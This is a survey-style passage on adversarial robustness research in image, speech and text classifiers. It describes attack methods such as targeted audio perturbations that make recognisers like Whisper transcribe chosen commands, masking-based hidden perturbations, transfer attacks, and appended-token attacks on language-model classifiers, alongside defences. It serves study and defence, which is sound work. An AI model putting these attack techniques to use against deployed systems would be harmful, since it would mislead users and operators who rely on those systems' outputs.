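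A classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − δ then has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. The limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. A classifier that uses only the strong value has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

The factor of 19 comes from two groups of inputs that look identical. When an attacker alters a typical input of class +1, its strong value still indicates +1, but its weak values now indicate −1. An unaltered input of class −1 looks the same if its strong value is wrong. A very accurate classifier has to answer −1 for these inputs, so it fails on the attacked ones, which are 19 times as common (95% against 5%). More data cannot help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the distribution itself.

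Yang and colleagues replied that photographs of different classes in standard collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both fully accurate and fully robust on them, whereas inputs of opposite classes in the artificial distribution can lie arbitrarily close together. They conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly.

This is a good reply to the claim that the conflict is unavoidable, but it doesn't refute the explanation of how networks become vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate and not robust. Only robust training finds the better one. A network that hasn't yet learned all the robust features will also lose accuracy when training stops it from using non-robust ones, even if no loss is necessary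 in principle. If this happens with photographs, the loss of accuracy should shrink with better methods and data, as it has on CIFAR-10.

Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training when there were more. The extra images apparently helped ordinary networks more, perhaps because those networks can learn from every useful pattern.

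### Classes that fill the space of pictures

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli proposed a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (March 2026). They studied the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they started with images of random noise and changed each one step by step until the network reached that confidence.

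They measured the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along independent directions:

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and in no others, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 3.6. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These two distances become more alike as the dimension rises. For high-dimensional sets, the measure gives only a lower bound, because a reliable estimate would need too many samples.

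| CIFAR-10 pictures of one class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs an ordinary network is confident about | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Inputs the most robust networks are confident about | about 250 | at least 150 |

The inputs that an ordinary network confidently classifies as cats therefore vary in nearly all 3,072 possible directions, and most of these inputs look like noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that they fill so much of the space that every picture, including every picture of a dog, is close to one of them. They call the mismatch with human categories exponential because volume tends to grow exponentially with dimension.

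They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and random pictures were further from those sets. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and people could recognise some samples from these classes. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratio ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and the samples were unrecognisable.

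To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues used a model in which the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left(0,\; \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right)^2$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-widths. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid is flat adds 1/6 to the squared distance. With D = 3,072, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension and about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

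A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, so the model does not explain why attacks within this usual limit succeed. In real networks, the measured distance falls almost to zero, so something besides dimension, such as the shape of the sets, must bring them so close.

The correlation across the 18 networks does not establish causation either. Adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately, and none of the networks was trained specifically to have a low dimension. Part of the correlation may also come from the sampling method. Random noise varies in all 3,072 directions. A tiny change to the noise is enough to make a fragile network confident, so its samples keep nearly all of that variation, while the larger changes required for a robust network can erase much of it.

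A classifier can be robust and accurate without having low-dimensional classes. The nearest-class classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof is perfectly robust on photographs when those of different classes are separated, but it also assigns a class to images of random static, so its classes fill the whole space of images. A better test of the geometric explanation would be to train networks to have low-dimensional classes and see whether they become more robust.

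### What the explanations predict

Bubeck and colleagues presented their four reasons as mutually exclusive, but a shortage of data, small networks and non-robust features can all contribute at once. The explanations differ in what they predict if researchers use more data or computation:

| Explanation | More data | More computation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Robust accuracy keeps rising | Helps only as far as it makes use of the data |
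| Computational hardness | Little help once there are enough examples | Little help unless it grows exponentially with the dimension |
| Networks too small | Requires still larger networks | Larger networks help |
| Non-robust features | Little help with ordinary training, more with adversarial training | The same |
| Unavoidable conflict with accuracy | No help beyond a fixed limit | No help beyond a fixed limit |
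| Classes of too high a dimension | Helps only if it lowers the dimension | Helps only if it lowers the dimension |

The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues fits the explanation that datasets and networks are both too small, since more images and more parameters each improved robustness. The feature explanation would predict the small benefit that Zimmerli and colleagues found from huge image collections, because most of their models had only ordinary training. Neither result rules out computational hardness, which could also appear as slow progress that requires rapidly increasing computation.

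Robust accuracy on the training pictures helps to distinguish between the explanations. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that, under attack, correctly classified about 93% of its training pictures but only 43.5% of test pictures. The network was large enough to fit its training set robustly, and training had found parameters that did so, but this robustness did not generalise well to the test pictures.

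Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On SVHN, adding it to a variant of adversarial training raised robust accuracy on test pictures from 54.4% to 62.4%, but lowered it on training pictures from about 88% to 70%. The network still failed on about 30% of training pictures, compared with about 38% of test pictures, so more data alone might not remove most of the remaining errors.

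## What happens in speech recognition?

Speech recognisers, like image classifiers, are vulnerable to small perturbations. An attacker who knows a recogniser's parameters can add quiet noise to a recording and change the transcript, often to a sentence the attacker chose. The finding that attacks transfer between models holds only partly for speech, because whether an attack on one recogniser also works on another depends heavily on how the two were trained. Adversarial training helps, but the best-defended recognisers still get more than half the words wrong under a white-box attack.

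A recording is a list of numbers, usually 16,000 per second, so five seconds of speech has 80,000 values, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of words rather than one label from a fixed list. Researchers therefore measure errors with the word error rate, which is the number of words the recogniser substitutes, omits or adds, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Added words can push the rate above 100%. An attacker may try only to raise this rate (an untargeted attack) or to make the recogniser output a particular sentence (a targeted attack).

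### How quiet is a small change?

Researchers usually state the size of an audio perturbation in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which every 20 decibels is a factor of ten in amplitude. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared the largest value of the perturbation δ with the largest value of the recording x:

$$20 \log_{10} \frac{\max_i |\delta_i|}{\max_i |x_i|}$$

At −31 decibels, the perturbation's peak is about 2.8% of the recording's peak. This measure is the ℓ∞ norm expressed in decibels relative to the recording's peak. Most later work uses the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares Euclidean lengths and has the opposite sign. At 40 decibels the speech is 100 times as large as the perturbation, at 27 decibels about 22 times, and at 9 decibels less than three times.

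Neither measure is a good guide to what people hear. A loud sound hides quieter sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, so a fairly strong perturbation may be inaudible under a vowel while a much weaker one is audible in a pause. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018) applied the kind of hearing model used in MP3 compression to place perturbations where speech would mask them. The set of allowed changes then differs between recordings and from moment to moment within each one.

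### Making a recogniser write a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a neural network that divides a recording into 50 frames per second and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. To read off a phrase, the program merges repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. Many sequences of symbols therefore give the same phrase, and the phrase's probability is the sum of theirs. Suppose a recording has two frames, each with a probability of 0.6 for "a" and 0.3 for the blank. The phrase "a" can come from "a" twice, "a" then blank, or blank then "a", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. The transcription loss is minus the logarithm of the phrase's probability.

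The attack uses the same loss with the attacker's sentence t in place of the correct one:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{with the loudness of } \delta \text{ at most } \tau$$

Here c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation quiet and making it succeed. Whenever the search finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit τ and continues from there until it can't find a quieter one.

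Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings and chose ten wrong sentences for each. Their attack made DeepSpeech transcribe all 1,000 sentences exactly, with perturbations averaging −31 decibels. Making it transcribe nothing was easier and took perturbations below −45 decibels. They also made it transcribe classical music as speech, with perturbations of about −20 decibels.

Goodfellow and colleagues fooled image networks with a single step along the gradient. The same method could cause transcription errors in DeepSpeech, but it could not produce a chosen sentence. The loss soon stopped falling in the direction of the step, so near-linearity does not explain the targeted attacks on DeepSpeech.

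These perturbations were quiet but audible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues used masking to hide theirs in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). Their attack first finds a small perturbation that works. It then drops the limit on amplitude and adds a penalty wherever the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold, calculated for each frequency in short overlapping windows. The attack made the Lingvo recogniser produce all 1,000 target sentences exactly, while Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without a mistake.

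Qin and colleagues played recordings to 80 people. When people heard them one at a time, they said 19% of the originals were noisy, compared with 23% of the masked adversarial examples and 66% of those made by Carlini and Wagner's method. But when people heard an original and its masked version together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%.

Both kinds of perturbation failed completely in simulated rooms, where echoes alter the sound. Optimising over many random rooms raised the success rate to about 63%, but every listener then heard noise. Adding masking lowered the success rate to about 50%, and listeners heard noise 83% of the time. *Imperio* (2019) describes attacks that work through loudspeakers in real rooms, even when the microphone picks up only reflected sound. These attacks targeted hybrid recognisers, which combine a neural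 network with an older statistical model of speech.

### Larger recognisers and more training data

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, was trained on up to about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech and copes well with ordinary noise. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also withstands noise tailored to cause errors. The table shows word error rates on 75 recordings for four multilingual versions of Whisper and for a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on a much smaller collection. The white noise was as strong as the speech.

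| Recogniser | Parameters | Unaltered | White noise, 0 dB | Tailored noise, 40 dB | Tailored noise, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

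Tailored noise with a hundredth of the amplitude of the speech did slightly more damage to the largest model than white noise as strong as the speech. Whisper small was trained on far more speech than the SpeechBrain recogniser and did far better in white noise, but it did no better under attack. This matches the small benefit that Zimmerli and colleagues found from training on huge picture collections. Larger versions of Whisper resisted attacks better, as larger image models do.

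Targeted attacks also worked. Olivier and Raj tried to make each model transcribe 17 recordings as "OK Google, browse to evil.com", and succeeded on 53% to 100% of them, depending on the model. The attack worked on 82% of the recordings for the largest model, but the noise had to be louder, at an average of 26.6 decibels.

Multilingual versions of Whisper have a further weak point, because they identify the language before transcribing. A brief attack on language identification alone, at 45 decibels, raised the medium model's word error rate above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, two languages with little training data. A single perturbation added to any recording raised the error rate by 20 to 40 points in every language tested.

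Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, left the speech untouched and put 0.64 seconds of noise in front of it. Whisper ends a transcript by producing a special marker. They optimised the noise over many recordings to make that marker the most likely first output, which would leave the transcript empty. For each of eight versions of Whisper, a single noise clip produced empty transcripts for 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings, while random noise of the same length had no effect. The attack's few failures were mostly on long recordings. Larger models were almost as vulnerable as smaller ones. This threat model differs from the usual one because the attacker adds a separate sound, which probably resembles static, instead of slightly altering every part of the speech.

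### Speech denoisers

Adversarial perturbations can disrupt speech denoisers, although these models are designed to remove noise. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked four recent denoisers and could make all of them produce gibberish, even when the recording had almost no background noise. They used PGD to lower a standard intelligibility score, and kept the perturbation 12 decibels below the calculated masking threshold because people had been able to hear earlier masked attacks.

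Fifteen audio researchers then listened to results from three of the denoisers. They could understand the attacked recordings reasonably well before denoising but could make out almost no words afterwards. When asked to tell attacked recordings from originals, they were right 59% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

The fourth denoiser, Full-SubNet+, seemed much more robust. But its gradients often grew to 10³⁰ or more during the attack, which made the search for a perturbation unstable. Its apparent robustness may therefore disappear under an attack that does not use its gradients, as happened with several image defences. Model size made little difference to robustness.

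Targeted attacks on denoisers were less successful. Judging by the intelligibility score, the output contained the attacker's sentence, but listeners could barely hear it. Schwarzer and colleagues also could not find one inaudible perturbation that worked for many recordings, so their attacker has to know in advance what the speaker will say.

### Do attacks transfer between recognisers?

For years, optimised perturbations seemed to transfer only rarely between speech recognition models. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, reports that most papers had not tested for transfer, and that those that had tried mostly failed. *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) reports that later tests found almost no targeted transferability, even between copies of DeepSpeech2 trained with identical settings and the same random seed.

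The contrast with images arises partly because the attacks have different goals. In the MNIST tests of Szegedy and colleagues, any wrong label counted, whereas a targeted speech attack has to make the recogniser output the whole target sentence. If each of 30 characters had an independent 90% chance of surviving the move to another recogniser, the complete sentence would survive only about 4% of the time.

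In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022) identified six factors that affect targeted transferability: the type of input, the type of output, the length of the output, the size of the vocabulary, the use of recurrent networks (which process a recording frame by frame and carry information forward), and a standard preprocessing step that summarises the frequencies in each frame.

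*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation, that the perturbations in the early tests fitted DeepSpeech too closely. As evidence, it cites CommanderSong, an attack optimised to survive random noise, which transferred from an open-source recogniser to the commercial service iFlytek. The two explanations are compatible, because controlling a long output precisely may require a perturbation to exploit details of one model.

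Olivier and colleagues then found that targeted attacks do transfer within one group of recognisers. These models learn first from unlabelled speech, for example by predicting hidden parts of a recording, and then from transcripts. The researchers optimised perturbations against two such models together, at 30 decibels, and tried them on twelve others. They measured success as one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence.

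| Recognisers attacked | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrained on similar unlabelled speech | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Two pretrained on other collections | 20% and 22% | 100% |
| Four without this kind of pretraining | 6% to 8% | 63% to 91% |

The last column is the average word error rate against the correct transcript, capped at 100%. Even recognisers that didn't output the attacker's chosen sentence usually made many mistakes, so the early failures were mainly of targeted attacks.

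Pretraining seems to make perturbations transfer between speech recognition models. In a controlled comparison of models with nearly the same design, perturbations transferred fairly well between pretrained models but hardly at all between a pretrained model and one trained from scratch. Olivier and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads different models to use overlapping features. Ilyas and colleagues explain transferability in a similar way, as do Stevinson and colleagues.

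*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks between even more closely related models. Many organisations take a public recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. The attacker in this study has only the public model and never queries the private one. Across four recognisers and three languages (Polish, Portuguese and Arabic), untargeted perturbations at 27 decibels raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. More private data hardly helped. In Polish, the error rate under attack was about 82% after 1,000 hours of further training, only four or five points lower than after 30 hours.

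Attacks still seem to need much louder noise to transfer between models without a common origin. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) optimised perturbations against DeepSpeech2 and tested them on unrelated recognisers. They added a term to the loss that makes the altered recording resemble a recording of the target sentence in the early layers of a separate speech model. This raised the success rate from 29.5% to 60% against a recent version of Whisper, from 26% to 62% against iFlytek's commercial service, and from 12.5% to 38.5% against Alibaba's. An attack counted as successful if more than half the characters in the transcript were wrong.

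The signal-to-noise ratio was only about 9 decibels, so anyone would hear the noise, and the result is weak evidence about changes that people would not notice. Still, loudness alone probably does not explain the result. The average word error rate on Whisper reached 77%, more than twice the rate that white noise as strong as the speech caused in Olivier and Raj's largest model.

Attacks still transfer poorly between denoisers. Schwarzer and colleagues found that their attacks failed on denoisers with a different design and did only minor damage to other versions of the same denoiser.

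### Do the defences carry over?

Adversarial training needs only a loss and a set of allowed changes, and speech recognition has both. Nafez and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with their own method, TransferBreaker, which trains on perturbations made against the public model and on perturbations made against the public and private models together. TransferBreaker also keeps the private model's internal representation of an attacked recording close to the public model's representation of the original.

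The table shows word error rates. The first two columns are averages over all models and languages. The surrogate column leaves out Arabic and one recogniser, and the white-box column gives the range over two recognisers in Polish and Portuguese.

| Training | Unaltered | Attack on the public model | Attack on a surrogate | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.4% | 92.6% | – | – |
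| Adversarial | 20.3% | 42.8% | 45.0% | 54% to 62% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% | 43.1% | 54% to 61% |

The surrogate attack is adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the defence, applies it to the public model using other recordings, and attacks the copy. This removes most of TransferBreaker's advantage over ordinary adversarial training, and a white-box attack removes all of it. Both defences help considerably, but more than half the words are still wrong under the white-box attack. Both also cause more mistakes on unaltered speech, just as robust image networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

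A simpler version of the defence shows why adversarial training searches for new perturbations at each step. In this version, the model was trained only on perturbations made against the fixed public model, and it became resistant mostly to the attacks used in training. For Whisper medium in Polish, the word error rate was 22.4% under attacks on the public model, but 57.6% under surrogate attacks and 65.8% under white-box attacks.

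Randomised smoothing looked promising for Whisper because Whisper already copes well with added random noise. In Olivier and Raj's brief test on the base model, smoothing reduced the word error rate under attack at 35 decibels from 90.3% to 35.6%. But it raised the error rate on unaltered speech from 3.4% to 9.6%, and stronger noise raised that to 18.9% without helping against the attack. They describe no attack that averages over the added noise, a technique that exposed weaknesses in several randomised image defences, so a stronger attack may push the error rate above 35.6%.

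The mathematical guarantee is harder to carry over to speech because it requires one answer to receive more than half the votes. Suppose a recogniser transcribes each word of a 20-word sentence the same way in 95% of noisy copies, independently of the other words. It then produces the same full transcript in only 36% of copies, so no transcript has a majority. A useful certificate would have to cover individual words or limit the number of errors.

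Cleaning the input has done worse than adversarial training. Nafez and colleagues placed two kinds of cleaner in front of Whisper medium and tested them with attacks made on the public model:

| Defence | Polish, unaltered | Polish, attacked | Portuguese, unaltered | Portuguese, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| Denoiser | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
| Diffusion model | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
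| Adversarial training | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |

These attacks were not designed to get past the cleaners, so the test was easy. An adaptive attacker could optimise through the cleaner and the recogniser together, and the work on denoisers suggests that the cleaner itself would be a target. Schwarzer and colleagues also tried protecting the denoisers with random noise. The noise gave partial protection, but only in amounts that harmed normal performance, and they did not test an attack designed to overcome it.

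### The lack of a common test

Speech recognition appears to have no established counterpart to AutoAttack or RobustBench. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) criticises most papers for still testing attacks on the same few older recognisers. Newer studies use modern recognisers, but their perturbation budgets range from 9 to 45 decibels and they define success differently. An attack that gets one word in five wrong in every target sentence would score 80% on Olivier and colleagues' measure but 0% on Carlini and Wagner's, which requires an exact match.

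Nafez and colleagues could adapt only two of AutoAttack's four attacks to speech recognition, the cross-entropy attack and Square Attack. They changed Square Attack to alter patches of time and frequency instead of pixels. The other two attacks rely on a ranking of class scores or a decision boundary between labels, neither of which is well defined for whole sentences.

They also tried eight attacks on TransferBreaker, all made against the public model. For Whisper medium in Polish, the word error rates were between 22.5% and 26.0%, so the result for transferred attacks does not depend on one weak method. The white-box figures come from a single gradient attack with 50 steps, and a stronger attack might raise them.

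## What happens in text classification?

Text classifiers also fail on small changes that leave the right answer the same, but it is much harder to say which changes to text are small. In 2020, researchers required a leading synonym-replacement attack to preserve grammar and meaning more strictly, and its success rate fell from about 90% to about 10%. Certified training and adversarial training also work on text, although each protects mainly against the kind of change it was designed for.

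### Why no change to a text is invisible

An attacker can change a pixel by 8/255 without anyone noticing, but words are discrete and can't be changed by such small amounts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) points out that two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change the right answer, because replacing a single word can drastically alter what a paragraph means (Jia and Liang, 2017, *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*).

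Researchers have therefore used several substitutes for a norm. The table applies four of them to a short negative film review: "Skip the film and buy the Philip Glass soundtrack CD." An attack is valid only if the altered review is still negative about the film.

| Kind of change | What is limited | Valid if it fools the classifier | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Number of characters changed | Skip the flim … | Ship the film … |
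| Synonyms | Replacements listed for each word | Skip the movie … | Jump the film … |
| Added sentences | Effect on the right answer | … CD. I went on a Tuesday. | … CD. Actually, see the film too. |
| Distance between embeddings | Distance between old and new words or sentences | Skip the films … | Watch the film … |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence. Words or sentences with similar uses have embeddings that are close together. Opposites such as "skip" and "watch" often appear in similar sentences, so their embeddings can be close too. Many attacks use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart.

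Morris and colleagues found that an attack changing "film" to "films" made BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, switch its answer from negative to positive. Limiting the number of changed letters is not enough to preserve meaning, because "ship" and "skip" differ by only one.

The right limits also depend on the attacker and the task. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs correct grammar, while someone sharing a pirated document may not care if readers notice the changes. In some tasks, an edit can keep the meaning and still change the right answer, such as replacing "why" with "wherefore" when the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

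### Early attacks: added sentences and synonyms

Jia and Liang attacked models that answer questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia. One paragraph says that Nikola Tesla left for Prague in 1880, and the question asks which city he moved to that year. Their program altered the details of the question, invented an answer of the same type, and combined them into a statement, such as one about a man called Tadakatsu moving to Chicago in 1881. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The attack then added to the paragraph whichever of the remaining sentences (up to five) produced the worst answer.

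Each model's score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the words of its answers matched the correct answers. The average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding an approved sentence chosen at random, without querying the model, still lowered the average to about 47. Adding ten words chosen by a search that ignored grammar lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7.

People scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 when the added sentence was chosen at random, and 79.5 on the stronger version, which counts only the worst of several attempts. Jia and Liang attribute much of the drop to 79.5 to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to appear under that scoring.

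The reading models overlooked important differences, such as the one between Tesla and Tadakatsu. Jia and Liang call this "overstability", and Tramèr and colleagues later found a similar excessive insensitivity in robust MNIST networks. Ordinary image networks instead react to changes that do not matter, so the attack shows that reading models are fragile but not that they share this weakness.

Attacks that alter existing words are a closer parallel to small image perturbations. *Breaking BERT* (2025) describes an early attack, DeepWordBug, that used misspellings to reduce a classifier's accuracy from 99% to 40% on spam emails and from 87% to 26% on film reviews. TextFooler (2019) ranks the words in a text by their importance to the classifier and replaces them one at a time with words that have similar embeddings. It reduced the accuracy of almost every model tested to below 10% while changing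 less than 20% of the words.

### How many synonym attacks were valid?

Morris and colleagues checked whether two such attacks, TextFooler and the older GeneticAttack, preserved meaning and grammar. GeneticAttack keeps a collection of altered texts and repeatedly combines and changes the most promising ones.

Many of the altered texts were invalid adversarial examples. In one positive film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as negative, which is arguably correct.

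On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. When people saw a mixture of real and altered film reviews, they classified 69.2% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

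Morris and colleagues then gave TextFooler stricter limits. They raised the minimum similarity between the embeddings of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. The table shows how often each version fooled BERT.

| Texts | Original limits | Strict limits |
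|---|---|---|
| IMDB, long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp, reviews of businesses | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR, single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI, pairs of sentences | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI, pairs of sentences | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity mattered most. Without it, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, even with the other strict limits in place. Removing the grammar check raised the success rate by less than two percentage points.

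Some of the drop may come from rejecting good synonyms along with bad ones. A weak search does not seem to be the main reason, at least on MR, where the strict version of TextFooler succeeded 10.6% of the time with about 27 queries per text. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 12.0% of the time with about 4,400 queries. But both searched only for word replacements, and Morris and colleagues leave open how BERT would do against careful paraphrases of whole sentences.

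Some attacks were still invalid under the strict limits, since people's ratings averaged only about 4. A later study, *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), found that four common ways of choosing replacement words all produce many that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One cause is that a dictionary lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so "jump" may replace "skip" where that sense doesn't fit. BERT is therefore vulnerable to some harmless synonyms, but much less often than the success rates of 85% to 95% imply.

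### Proofs against word substitutions

If each word has a fixed list of allowed replacements, a defender can try to prove that no combination of them changes the classifier's answer. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) did this for IMDB reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They allowed each word at most eight replacements with similar embeddings, and used a language model to remove those that made the text much less natural.

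The median review had 10³¹ possible versions, about as many as if 65 of its words each had two alternatives. That is too many to check, so Jia and colleagues used interval bounds, as in the proofs for images. Suppose the first number in the embedding is 0.20 for "film", 0.30 for "movie" and 0.25 for "picture". That number's starting range is then 0.20 to 0.30, and the other numbers get ranges in the same way. The resulting box contains all three words, but also many points that match no word, which can make the bounds too loose.

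To tighten them, the network learns to rearrange the embeddings so that each word and its replacements fit in a small box. Without this step, no network of the main type tested had a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the reviews used to choose settings. The table shows results on 1,000 test reviews, where the attack was a version of GeneticAttack.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
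|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary, with randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The last network's robust accuracy on these reviews must be between 74.2% and 75.0%. Certified training lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81%, a loss similar to that in robust image networks. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

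These figures are far above the 35% certified accuracy of the best methods on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget. But the tasks are hard to compare, because random guessing is 50% accurate on IMDB and only 10% accurate on CIFAR-10.

Jia and colleagues also considered a simpler defence, which gives a word and all its replacements the same embedding. But those replacements have their own replacements, and following these chains put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary into one group, including both "good" and "bad". The same problem arises on the line between a cat and a truck, where a series of harmless steps must eventually change the right answer.

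The proofs cover only the listed word replacements, so they don't apply if an attacker uses a different dictionary, makes a typing error or inserts a word. If a listed replacement changes the meaning of the text, the proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly give the same label.

Interval bounds also work poorly for large language models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they become too loose to be useful for a network as deep as BERT. Its smoothing method reached a certified accuracy of 76.45% on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp.

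Some recent work still uses small networks. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) trained networks whose outputs change slowly and smoothly as the embeddings change. It reports "certified robust accuracy" of up to 92.3% for one network on IMDB, but this was measured with an attack and counts only reviews that the network classified correctly before the attack. The network's clean accuracy was 79.4%, so it classified about 73% of all reviews correctly under attack.

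### Do larger language models make more robust classifiers?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam and judging film reviews. Their main attack adds ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a text and searches for a combination that causes an error. A reader would usually notice the addition, but Howe and colleagues checked samples to make sure it did not change the right answer.

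Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam classification, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the altered texts to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of altered and unaltered texts. After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further training brought it below 5%. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved, whereas most adversarially trained image networks lose accuracy on unaltered images.

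Morris and colleagues found no significant benefit from training BERT on altered texts, but they made those texts only once, before training. Their result does not contradict the finding that repeatedly attacking the model as it trains helps. The choice of attack also matters. When Howe and colleagues trained on random tokens instead, their main attack still succeeded more than half the time. Similarly, training on random noise does little for image networks.

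Larger models needed fewer altered texts to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation. They were also more robust than smaller models when the attacker inserted the tokens shortly before the end instead of at the end. No model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the beginning. As with images, robustness to one kind of change did not guarantee robustness to a similar-looking one.

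Attackers had the advantage at every model size tested. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. Attackers needed more computation against larger models, so Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. This extrapolates far beyond the models tested, and the figures apply to only one attack method and one defense method.

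More recent tests also suggest that more capable models are not necessarily more robust classifiers. In *Semantics as a Shield* (2025), a misleading addition to the input reduced GPT-5's accuracy at judging sentiment from 93.0% to 47.5%, about chance level. The older GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 85.0%. *ZeroGAR* (2026) tested language models that classify linked documents. Attacks on the text lowered accuracy by more than 22% in relative terms for three systems built on newer models, compared with 16% for one built on the older and weaker Vicuna-7B. A possible reason is that models that understand text better also rely on it more.

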